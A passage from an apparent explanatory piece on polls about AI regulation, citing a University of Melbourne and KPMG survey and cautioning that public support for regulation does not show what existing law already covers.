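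Questions that name a harm, by contrast, draw more support. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25. Seventy per cent thought AI regulation was necessary, and 87% wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation. Neither survey assigned the wordings at random, so the gaps may reflect differences in topic as well as phrasing.

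These majorities don't settle whether AI needs its own laws. Someone who wants AI "regulated" might be satisfied if the government enforced discrimination law against the retail chain, but most polls don't offer that option. The Melbourne survey asked more directly whether current laws were adequate to make AI safe, and 43% said they were. But most respondents didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Their answers are good evidence that people don't feel protected, but they aren't a reliable guide to what the law already covers.
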